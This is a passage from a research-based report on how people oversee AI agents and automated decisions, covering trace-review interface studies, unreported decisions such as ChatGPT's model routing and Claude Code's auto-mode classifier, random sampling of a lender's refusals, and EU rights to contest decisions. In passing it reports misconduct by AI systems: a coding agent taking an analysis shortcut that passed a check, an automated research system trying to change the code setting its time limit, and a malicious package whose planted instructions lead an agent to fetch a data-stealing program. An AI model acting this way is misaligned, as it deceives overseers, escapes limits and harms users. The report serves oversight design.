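For the final experiment, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions beneath the agent's answer and linked each one to highlighted text and screenshots in the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. In each set of four, the agent had got two right and two wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d (the measure from the apartment experiments) that corrects for small samples. For two separate groups, it is:

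g = (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

The part before the last bracket is d. The bracket shrinks d slightly, because d tends to overestimate the difference in small samples. df is the total number of observations minus two.

When people correctly identified an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so d is −41 / 62, or about −0.67. The correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

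| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

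People who missed an error became more confident, which makes them less likely to look again or ask a colleague. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside the requirements contributed, because the interface showed one even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

With 12 people, all of these results are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster error finding may be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It was calculated as if every judgement were independent, although each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in accuracy from 73% to 77%, a study would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements per interface, compared with the 48 in this one.

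Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. That may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces, since someone who looks up the ticket prices herself doesn't depend on either one.

### Would better tools be enough?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users can't oversee agents unaided. An overseer has to know what an agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing and control what it is allowed to do. Without these, she can't intervene at the right moment, even if she has a pause button, because she can't tell when to press it.

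Passi and Singh think builders focus on ways to intervene because adding an approval prompt is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. As an example of an unusable account, they cite a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

They also observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

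In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher had a quick check for such tasks. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one leg's line on the graph should rise as the other's falls. This check would reveal that an agent had plotted the wrong data, but it could miss a one-frame shift because the lines could still alternate.

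These cases are good evidence that overseers need to know the subject. A reviewer who didn't know that the laboratory averages each fly separately could read every step and see nothing wrong. The lender's officer likewise has to know how a self-employed person's income should be calculated. But the cases come from one laboratory whose staff were looking for failures by agents, and they don't test whether a better display would help.

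Stating the method in advance also has drawbacks. The laboratory debated how much of it to include in the agent's instructions. When the instructions were sparse, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions, but writing full instructions meant doing much of the scientific work for it.

Others put more faith in design. Mozannar and colleagues call effective interaction with people a key solution to agents' shortcomings, and several newer tools try to make that interaction easier. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding agents' traces on 20 people and reports that they understood the traces and located errors more accurately and quickly than with an ordinary log. But people who are asked where an error is already know that there is one, which makes the task easier than noticing an error unprompted. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how well eight people could find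 information in a trace, which is also easier than noticing that an answer is wrong.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, of which only three were needed to check the answer. The other steps were mostly scrolling, loading pages and dead ends. Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depends on. It then opens live copies of those pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the evidence.

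Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that gave links to sources. Participants could see the list of the agent's steps in both. The agent got four of the eight answers wrong, and participants had to submit the right ones. When they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 6.05 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

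With both HANSEL and the final Grunde-McLaughlin interface, people worked faster and felt more confident, but they didn't clearly catch more errors. Across the two experiments, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed and only HANSEL's participants had to supply a correct answer. Still, it gives little support to the idea that better tools will be enough to make people catch errors reliably.

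The time saved could still be valuable if an officer uses it to check more files and her greater confidence doesn't make her careless.

Passi and Singh also want better tools, such as outputs that users can click to see the steps behind them. They say organizations that deploy agents should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Before adopting an agent, an organization should also secure access to its logs and settle how long the supplier must keep them.

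### A record in layers

The dilemma between full steps and summaries is less severe if the record has layers, each linked to the one below. For the lender's agent, they might look like this:

| Layer | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Outcome and assumptions | "Average income: 2,900 a month. Assumed that the draft accounts are final. Could not find a bank statement for March." |
| Evidence for each claim | The pages of the accounts behind the 2,900, the calculation and the entry in the public register |
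| Raw log | Every file the agent opened and every command it ran, in order, with the results |

This is a form of progressive disclosure, and what the agent could not find is an especially important part of the top layer. One participant preferred the specification display because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the flowchart and citation displays suggested more certainty than the agent's work justified.

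Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that the middle layer treat claims about actions differently from claims about results. A claim about an action, such as "posted a comment", can link to the command that performed it. A claim about a result, such as "all tests pass", should link to the action that checked it, and the interface should mark the claim if the log contains no such action. For the lender, "income verified" should open the accounts and the bank statements that the agent compared, and the officer should see at once if the agent never compared them.

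The raw log should come from the software that runs the agent, and the lender should keep it where the agent can't edit it. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that ran into a time limit and tried to change the code that set it. The log can also serve as the audit trail if the lender keeps copies of the web pages and a record of who approved what.

In practice, a language model would write the upper layers. HANSEL's model found 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were correct. It can select only from pages the agent visited, so it can't show a better source that the agent never opened. The lenient model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study is a reason to show the officer the evidence itself, not just a check mark from another model.

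Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a handwritten list of requirements and assumptions, and a working system would probably make more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested linked evidence with working software but without a list of assumptions. The final Grunde-McLaughlin interface came closest to combining all the layers, but its users caught no more errors than people using the ordinary trace. Participants in both experiments could see the agent's full list of steps with either interface, so the results don't show how much the bottom layer adds.

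Flagging claims that no action supports might work better than using check marks, because a flag would direct the officer's attention to a possible error instead of reassuring her. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only the agents' reports, so they did not test whether such flags help readers catch errors.

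## Automatic decisions that nobody is told about

An officer can question a refusal or check an agent's log only if she knows it exists. Under the lender's stricter rule, officers review 336 of the month's 10,000 refusals. The system closes the other 9,664 by itself, without showing officers anything about them, and 60 of them are wrong. Each of the 9,664 is an unreported automatic decision, a judgement that a system makes and acts on without telling the overseer or the affected person.

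### Closed cases, permitted actions and altered services

No person reviews the lender's 9,664 refusals. The applicants learn the outcome by letter, but they may not know that nobody looked at their files. In other settings the affected person knows even less. If hiring software ranks a candidate too low for any recruiter to open her file, she will probably assume that somebody read it and preferred someone else.

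Software can also allow or block an action on a user's behalf. When a programming agent tries to delete a folder, another model may classify the command as safe and let it run. If that classification is wrong, the user may find out only when she needs the folder. If the model blocks a command she wanted, the agent may reach the goal in a way she didn't choose.

A silent change to a service is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user still receives something that looks normal. A different model may answer her question, a social network may show her post to fewer people, or a chatbot may deliberately give a weaker answer than it could. She has no refusal to object to, and she can rarely compare the result with what she would otherwise have received.

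The time available for reporting also differs. An officer can still reopen an overdraft refusal a week later, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may act on the answer within minutes. A monthly report showing that a different model wrote the answer would come too late.

### A filter that most users had not noticed

Facebook's News Feed shows users only some of what their friends post. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a hypothetical friend's public post would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered posts. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

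The researchers then used a tool they had built to show each person all of her friends' posts beside the posts that had reached her feed. Fifteen of the 25 were very surprised. Eleven found they had misjudged friends whose posts Facebook had hidden, and seven of the eleven had assumed those friends never posted. One had taken a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that the two of them weren't close.

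Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry at first. But 21 came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges that didn't concern them. Each participant could rearrange ten shown and ten hidden posts, and moved 17% of them on average. Participants disagreed more with the filter's choice of friends and moved 43% of them to a different category.

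Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had begun adjusting what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt the company had lied to her.

This suggests that people can forgive a hidden filter, but the evidence is weak. If the ten people who didn't reply were all less satisfied, the total would be 16 out of 40. The study had no control group and relied on self-reported behaviour. Participants could also inspect what Facebook had hidden, and most of it was trivial. The stakes are higher for a refused applicant who learns that no person read her application, and she usually can't see how the system would have treated her under other settings.

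The finding about who notices a filter applies more directly to oversight. People who knew about Facebook's filter used the site more actively than the others, but they had not been on it noticeably longer, and Facebook had not hidden a noticeably larger share of their friends' posts. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned the figures Facebook gives managers on how many people each post reaches. Seven people are too few to show that the figures made the difference, especially since page managers are active users anyway. But years of looking at the feed had not revealed the filter to most people. Similarly, a loan officer could read 336 flagged refusals a month for ten years and learn nothing about the rest.

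### Admitting to AI use and being caught

People react badly when they learn that someone has used AI, even if that person tells them. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, consistently placed less trust in people and firms that disclosed AI use.

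*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the fall. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI-text detector.

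Schilke and Reimann take the larger penalty for exposure as a reason to be upfront. But a firm that cares only about its reputation would also consider how likely exposure is. Concealment costs it less trust on average if:

P(exposure) × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing

If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24 (an invented figure), concealment loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. A lender could reasonably expect that most applicants would never discover how it handled their files, so the threat of lost trust gives it only a weak reason to tell them. The need to find wrong refusals is a stronger reason, and it applies even if nobody would ever expose the lender.

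The experiments also measured trust in people who used AI, not trust in an AI system, and did not test whether anyone spotted bad work. Schilke and Reimann suggest that AI use makes work seem less legitimate where people expect human effort. That probably applies to an applicant who thought a loan officer was assessing her, but less to the officer, who already knows that software makes most of the decisions.

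Lower trust is useful to an overseer if it mainly affects the decisions that are wrong, but labels don't necessarily have that effect. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false. The loss of trust may also depend on which disclosure is used. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures about AI use in news and found that only some created a conflict between transparency and trust.

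### When ChatGPT switched models

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that the service sometimes answered their messages with a model other than the one they had chosen. In a response that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, said the company was testing a "safety routing system" that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Routing happened separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

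According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own investigation, OpenAI had mentioned its plan to use routing for "acute distress" in a post on 2 September. But users who had read the post still couldn't tell whether the system had rerouted their own messages.

The Decoder reported that users were not notified of a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that they could not turn the switching off, and quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides".

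Naming the model on request helps only users who suspect that it was switched. Most of the Facebook users in Eslami's study didn't know there was a filter, so they would never have asked about one. A chatbot's statement about which model is running is also weaker evidence than a label that ordinary software attaches to the reply.

OpenAI did use such a label. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, a commenter quoted OpenAI's explanation of a note that sometimes appears under ChatGPT's replies. The note reads "Used GPT-5" and explains that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care.

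The label did not end the complaints. The user who wrote *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* had seen the label repeatedly and still objected, because they had selected GPT-4o and found the replacement's replies more filtered and less spontaneous. The complaint was partly about losing the choice of model, which a label cannot restore. A user also needs to know why the system switched before she can correct a misunderstanding, such as when she is writing a novel about grief and the system mistakes the narrator's words for her own.

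OpenAI had a serious reason to treat such conversations differently. It reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. That figure concerns changes to how ChatGPT responds and is not a reason to switch models without telling the user. A note can name the model that answered without telling a distressed user that software had classified her as distressed, which might upset her.

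Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model decline a request without giving reasons, but forbids it from giving a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise. Users should therefore be told when Claude withholds help, even if they aren't told why, so that they can look elsewhere. Turley said OpenAI aims to give answers that follow its Model Spec, the company's rules for model behaviour.

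Rules about a model's answers don't fully cover a switch between models, because the software that chooses the model acts before the model answers. Even if the replacement answers honestly and as well as it can, the user may get something other than what she asked for. To cover this case, a company needs a rule about the whole service, including the software that selects the model.

### What Claude Code reports about its own decisions

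Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic decisions, and it reports its refusals in more detail than its approvals. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without a check, except for some protected files. Rules set by the user determine whether some other actions can run. A second model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow most of the rest, including many shell commands.

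When the classifier blocks an action, a notice appears near the input box. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example "bash denied by auto mode · Blocked by classifier · /permissions". The notice names the tool (here bash, which runs shell commands) but not the command. A list of recent blocks includes the action, but shows only Claude's description of a shell command. To see the exact command, the user has to find it in the conversation, where the interface may have folded it into a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands".

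This is progressive disclosure, but the first layer gives the user little reason to look further. She can't tell from "Blocked by classifier" whether the agent tried to download a harmless package or to publish her company's code. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the reason Claude receives usually names the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Adding that name and the command's destination to the notice would help the user decide whether to look further.

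The notice and the list are fairly new. According to *Auto Mode*, a guide by an outside developer, early versions blocked commands silently, and a later update added both. Claude Code still blocks an action without a notice or a list entry if the classifier returns no usable verdict, though a message appears with the action in the conversation.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when she approves the action it asks about. An agent can therefore be blocked up to 19 times before control returns to her, as long as no three blocks come in a row. If there is no one to ask, Anthropic's early engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes ending the run at the limit, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude keeps working.

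When the classifier approves an action, the action runs. It stays in the conversation, but the list of recent blocks doesn't include it, so the list can't help a user find dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly approved. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier classifier, the system let through about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, or 17%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The system also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000.

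Suppose those rates hold and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an invented figure. In 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so the list of blocked actions would be mostly false alarms. The other 17 dangerous actions would be among more than 99,000 approved ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

The user could have recognized many of those 17 if auto mode had asked her. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, which she would know. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

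Other misses would be hard for anyone to spot. Willison describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the program it downloads steals data. A notice that Claude had run it would probably not have alarmed the user either.

A restriction can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If a user tells Claude not to upload code until she has reviewed it, the classifier reads her instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop that message, which removes the restriction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force. For example, a user can require a prompt before every upload and leave other actions to the classifier.

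Restoring every prompt would not necessarily be safer, since auto mode blocked far more planted commands than Anthropic's human testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own modes, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap. It took a later review to find harm that users had approved or never noticed, and users of either mode would benefit from such a review.

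### Four ways to report

An organization can report automatic decisions in four ways, which serve different purposes: a notice for each decision, a periodic count, a searchable log, or a random sample that people review.

| Form | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice each time | One decision, while someone can still change it | Whatever people stop reading | 9,664 notices a month |
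| Periodic count | A change in how many cases the system closes, or whose | Every individual mistake | A short monthly report |
| Searchable log | Any decision that someone looks for | Mistakes that nobody suspects | Storage, and time for each search |
| Random sample | How often unreviewed decisions are wrong | Most individual mistakes | 50 hours for 300 files at ten minutes each |

Notices work when the decisions are rare or the reader can do something about them. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, so a developer there could reasonably read every notice. The lender's officers could not, because even five seconds for each of 9,664 notices would take more than 13 hours a month, and only one notice in 161 would concern a wrong refusal.

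A count takes almost no time to read, and it can expose a sudden fault. If the system usually closes 600 refusals of self-employed applicants a month and then closes 1,100, somebody should investigate. But if it makes the same 60 mistakes every month, the count won't reveal them. The lender should break the count down by type of loan and applicant, because a rise in one group can go unnoticed in a total of 9,664.

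Nobody has to read a log until a question arises. An officer can use it when an applicant appeals, and an auditor can use it to compare groups. Claude Code lets an organization capture the exact input of the actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks, which gives a reviewer more information than Claude's own descriptions. The lender should record approvals and routine refusals in the same way as unusual ones, because a log of only the cases the system flagged as suspicious would leave out the mistakes it didn't flag.

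### Would reporting everything bring back the overload?

Notifying officers about every unreviewed file would undo much of the benefit of the stricter rule, and they would probably be closing the notices unread by the second month. The objection to reporting everything is therefore sound in the case of officers.

The concern about overload doesn't apply to the applicants. Five officers can't read 9,664 letters, but each applicant gets only one. The lender already sends a refusal letter, so it can add a sentence explaining that software made the decision and no person reviewed it.

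Some people would get too many notices if they were told about every automatic decision. A Facebook user who received a message about every hidden post would be worse off than with no filter. She needs to be told once that the filter exists, and to have somewhere to check whether it is hiding a particular friend's posts. ChatGPT's label suits a different situation, in which each switch affects a single reply that the user is about to read anyway.

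Reporting can also help people get around a control. A fraudster who learns exactly which figure led a lender to refuse her application can change that figure in the next one. The lender may have to leave some details out of the letter, but it can keep them in a log for officers and auditors. It can tell every applicant that software made the decision, without revealing how the fraud check works.

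### What a random sample can find

A random sample can reveal errors that neither the rule nor the applicants have noticed, without asking officers to read everything. It has to be random, because a sample that officers choose will reflect the errors they already expect. If the lender draws 300 of the 9,664 unreviewed refusals, the chance that the sample contains none of the 60 wrong ones is:

P(no wrong refusals) ≈ (1 − 60 / 9,664)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

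On average, the monthly sample contains just under two wrong refusals, so even officers who recognize every mistake they see will find none in about 15% of months. Reviewing the sample corrects very few errors directly and is mainly useful as a measurement.

A sample with no errors is weak evidence that few refusals are wrong. After 300 files without an error, a 1% error rate, or about 97 wrong refusals a month, is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. The lender would need to draw about 470 files to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60.

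Officers also miss errors. If careful officers recognize 90% of the wrong refusals they see, the chance of finding none rises to about 18%. If hurried officers recognize 40%, the chance is about 47%. A poorly reviewed sample therefore makes the system look better than it is.

Carefully reviewing sampled files takes time away from the alerts. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 sampled files would take 50 of the lender's 200 hours and cut the time per alert from 36 minutes to about 27. At 36 minutes a file, the sample would take 180 hours and leave only 20 for the alerts.

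Over a year, monthly samples of 300 add up to 3,600 files. These would contain about 22 wrong refusals, though the number would usually vary between 13 and 32 by chance. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly and to notice if it doubles. But a new fault could harm applicants for months before the sample makes it obvious, so the lender still needs the monthly counts to catch sudden changes.

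The lender can find more errors with the same number of files by splitting the sample between two groups. Of the 60 wrong refusals, 40 are among the 824 refusals that the original rule would have flagged but the stricter rule does not. The other 20 are among the remaining 8,840. If officers draw 150 files from each group each month, they can expect to find about seven wrong refusals a month in the smaller group and one every three months in the larger. That is about four times as many as they would find in a simple random sample of 300. To estimate the total number of errors, the lender has to scale each result up to the size of its group.

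Taking all 300 files from the smaller group would let officers find about 15 wrong refusals a month, but nobody would ever open any of the other 8,840 files. If the system began making a new kind of mistake there, one that its score doesn't detect, the lender would have to wait for the applicants to notice.

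## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Under the stricter rule, officers correct 126 of the lender's 200 wrong refusals each month. The other 74 stand, 60 because the rule never flagged them and 14 because an officer opened the file and missed the mistake. A random sample will turn up a few of these, but the rest will be corrected only if the applicants object.

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. A right of appeal doesn't guarantee it. A challenge fails unless the applicant can learn that there was a decision and that software had a part in it, find a reason for it that she can check, send in a correction, and reach somebody who can change the outcome.

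### Learning of the decision and the software's part in it

A loan applicant expects an answer, so she will learn that the lender has refused her. She needs to know the outcome, its date and the deadline for objecting. When a social network quietly shows someone's post to fewer people, that person isn't expecting a decision and can't begin to challenge it without a notice.

The applicant also needs a sentence on what the software did, such as whether it decided alone or an officer confirmed its refusal. She doesn't need the model's name, its accuracy or the number of factors it uses.

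In the European Union, a person's rights depend partly on the software's role in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can ask whether a company makes such decisions about her and get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

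These rights suit the 60 applicants whose files nobody opened. It is less clear whether they cover the other 14, because an officer looked at each of those files. If the officer only clicked to confirm, there is a good argument that the software made the decision in substance, but an applicant would struggle to make it without knowing what the officer did.

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so the right still applies when an officer is involved. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere.

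A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. That seems correct for the lender's 60 unreviewed mistakes, but Article 86 could help with the 14 reviewed ones. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, asks for an explanation that enables consumers to challenge the decision, not just an account of how the system works.

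Under Articles 15 and 86, people get information only if they ask for it. Someone who thinks a loan officer turned her down has no reason to ask about software. Article 26 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems for decisions about people to tell those people that they do, but it does not apply yet.

### When the rules apply

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the new dates. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The main provisions for the lender are as follows.

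| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information on request about automated decisions and their logic | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with safeguards such as human intervention | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | A system that can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 |
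| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation on request of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The Omnibus postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk but not Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the list of high-risk systems is in an annex, not in the postponed section. The lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, the applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

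The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus passed.

### A reason that she can check

The leading case on what counts as an adequate explanation concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated the customer a poor risk in an automated assessment. The customer asked how the assessment worked. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, an administrative court in Vienna thought the customer should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and the specific values that went into it.

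The EU's highest court took a different approach in February 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

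The lender uses the same formula to combine its forty factors for every applicant, so a woman who earns 3,100 a month could study the formula for a week without discovering that the system had used 2,100 as her income.

The court also suggested telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. With debt payments of 1,200 a month, the woman would have met the lender's 50% limit with an income of 2,400 (1,200 / 0.5). Since she earns more than that, she can see that something is wrong.

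But the lender could choose a different counterfactual. With an income of 2,100, she would also have met the limit if her debt payments had been 1,050, so the lender could accurately tell her, "You would have qualified with debt payments 150 lower." This would lead her away from the mistake, because she would start paying off debts instead of questioning the income figure. A counterfactual therefore needs to come with the figures the system used.

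She also needs the source and date of each figure. If the income of 2,100 came from a credit agency's old record, she can see why it is out of date and ask the agency to correct it. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. If the record stays uncorrected, the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.

### Sending a correction to someone who can act on it

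An applicant who has found a wrong figure needs to know where to send the right one, which document will prove it and when to expect an answer. The form should show her the disputed figure and let her attach a payslip, without asking for her whole application again.

An applicant may object to a decision even when the data behind it are correct. Her income may be unusually low because she was on parental leave, or she may think the 50% limit is unfair to people with irregular earnings. The form therefore needs a space for explanation. The reviewer also needs to be able to depart from the rule, because correcting a number would help the woman with the outdated income but not the one returning from leave.

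The reviewer needs a stored record of the original decision so she can compare the new evidence with what the system used. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but its listed purposes are detecting risks and monitoring the system, not answering appeals. It sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A lender's log might meet these requirements without showing where an applicant's income figure came from.

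The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the refusal. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system's design to let overseers disregard, override or reverse its output. This makes a reversal technically possible, but it doesn't give the applicant a right to reach the person who can make it. Article 22 of the GDPR provides that right for solely automated decisions.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether promoting awareness is enough, since a system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias. An officer who knows about the bias may still rely too much on the output if they have only two minutes for each appeal.

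An officer has already missed the mistakes in 14 applicants' cases. If an appeal returns to the same officer, she has to find fault with her own work as well as the system's. The lender can instead send each appeal to a colleague, who works out the applicant's income from the new documents before seeing the refusal.

### Two notices for the same applicant

Suppose the woman with the outdated income is one of the 60 whose files nobody opened. An exhaustive notice might run to several pages and include this passage:

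> Retail Credit Engine 4.2 assessed your application of 4 June using 40 weighted factors. The model combines 600 decision trees trained on 1.8 million past accounts. Your score was 604 (minimum 580). Contributions to the score: time at address, 6 years, +4; card balance as a share of limit, 31%, −2; income, 2,100 (source CRA-2), −18; length of employment, 4 years, +5; 36 further factors in Annex B. Affordability rule A7: ratio 0.571, maximum 0.500. Result: refuse. You have rights of access, rectification, erasure, restriction, portability and objection, and rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. To exercise them, write to the Data Protection Officer at the address in Annex C.

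A short notice could give the decisive facts, their source and the way to correct them:

> We refused your loan application of 4 June because your monthly debt payments are more than half of your monthly income. Our software made this decision, and no person reviewed it. It used debt payments of 1,200 (Northgate credit agency, May 2026) and an income of 2,100 (Northgate credit agency, January 2025). With the same debt payments, we would have approved the loan if your income were 2,400 or more. If a figure is wrong, you can send us a recent payslip or bank statement by 4 July, at any branch or through "Correct a figure" in your online account. You can also tell us about anything the figures leave out. A loan officer who can reverse the refusal will reply within ten days. You can ask for the full record of this decision at no cost.

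The exhaustive notice lists the wrong income, but as one of forty items and with a code for its source. Most of the detail around it is irrelevant, because her score was above the minimum and so none of the forty contributions caused the refusal. The affordability rule did, but the notice gives only the rule's number and a ratio. She would have to work out that the ratio is her debt payments divided by her income, then connect it with the figure of 2,100 several lines earlier.

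The short notice omits the score because it did not affect the decision. If her score had also been below the minimum, correcting her income might not have been enough, and the promise about an income of 2,400 would have been false. The lender should therefore list every reason that would have been enough for a refusal by itself.

Nobody has tested these two notices. The short one follows the court's standard more closely and puts the mistake where she can recognize it. An applicant might still overlook the date of the record or assume that a bank's figures must be right.

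### Billions of reasons and millions of appeals

Online platforms already give reasons and handle appeals on a vast scale. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" whenever a platform removes or restricts content for being illegal or against its rules, as the think tank ITIF explains in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). Platforms also send these statements to a public database.

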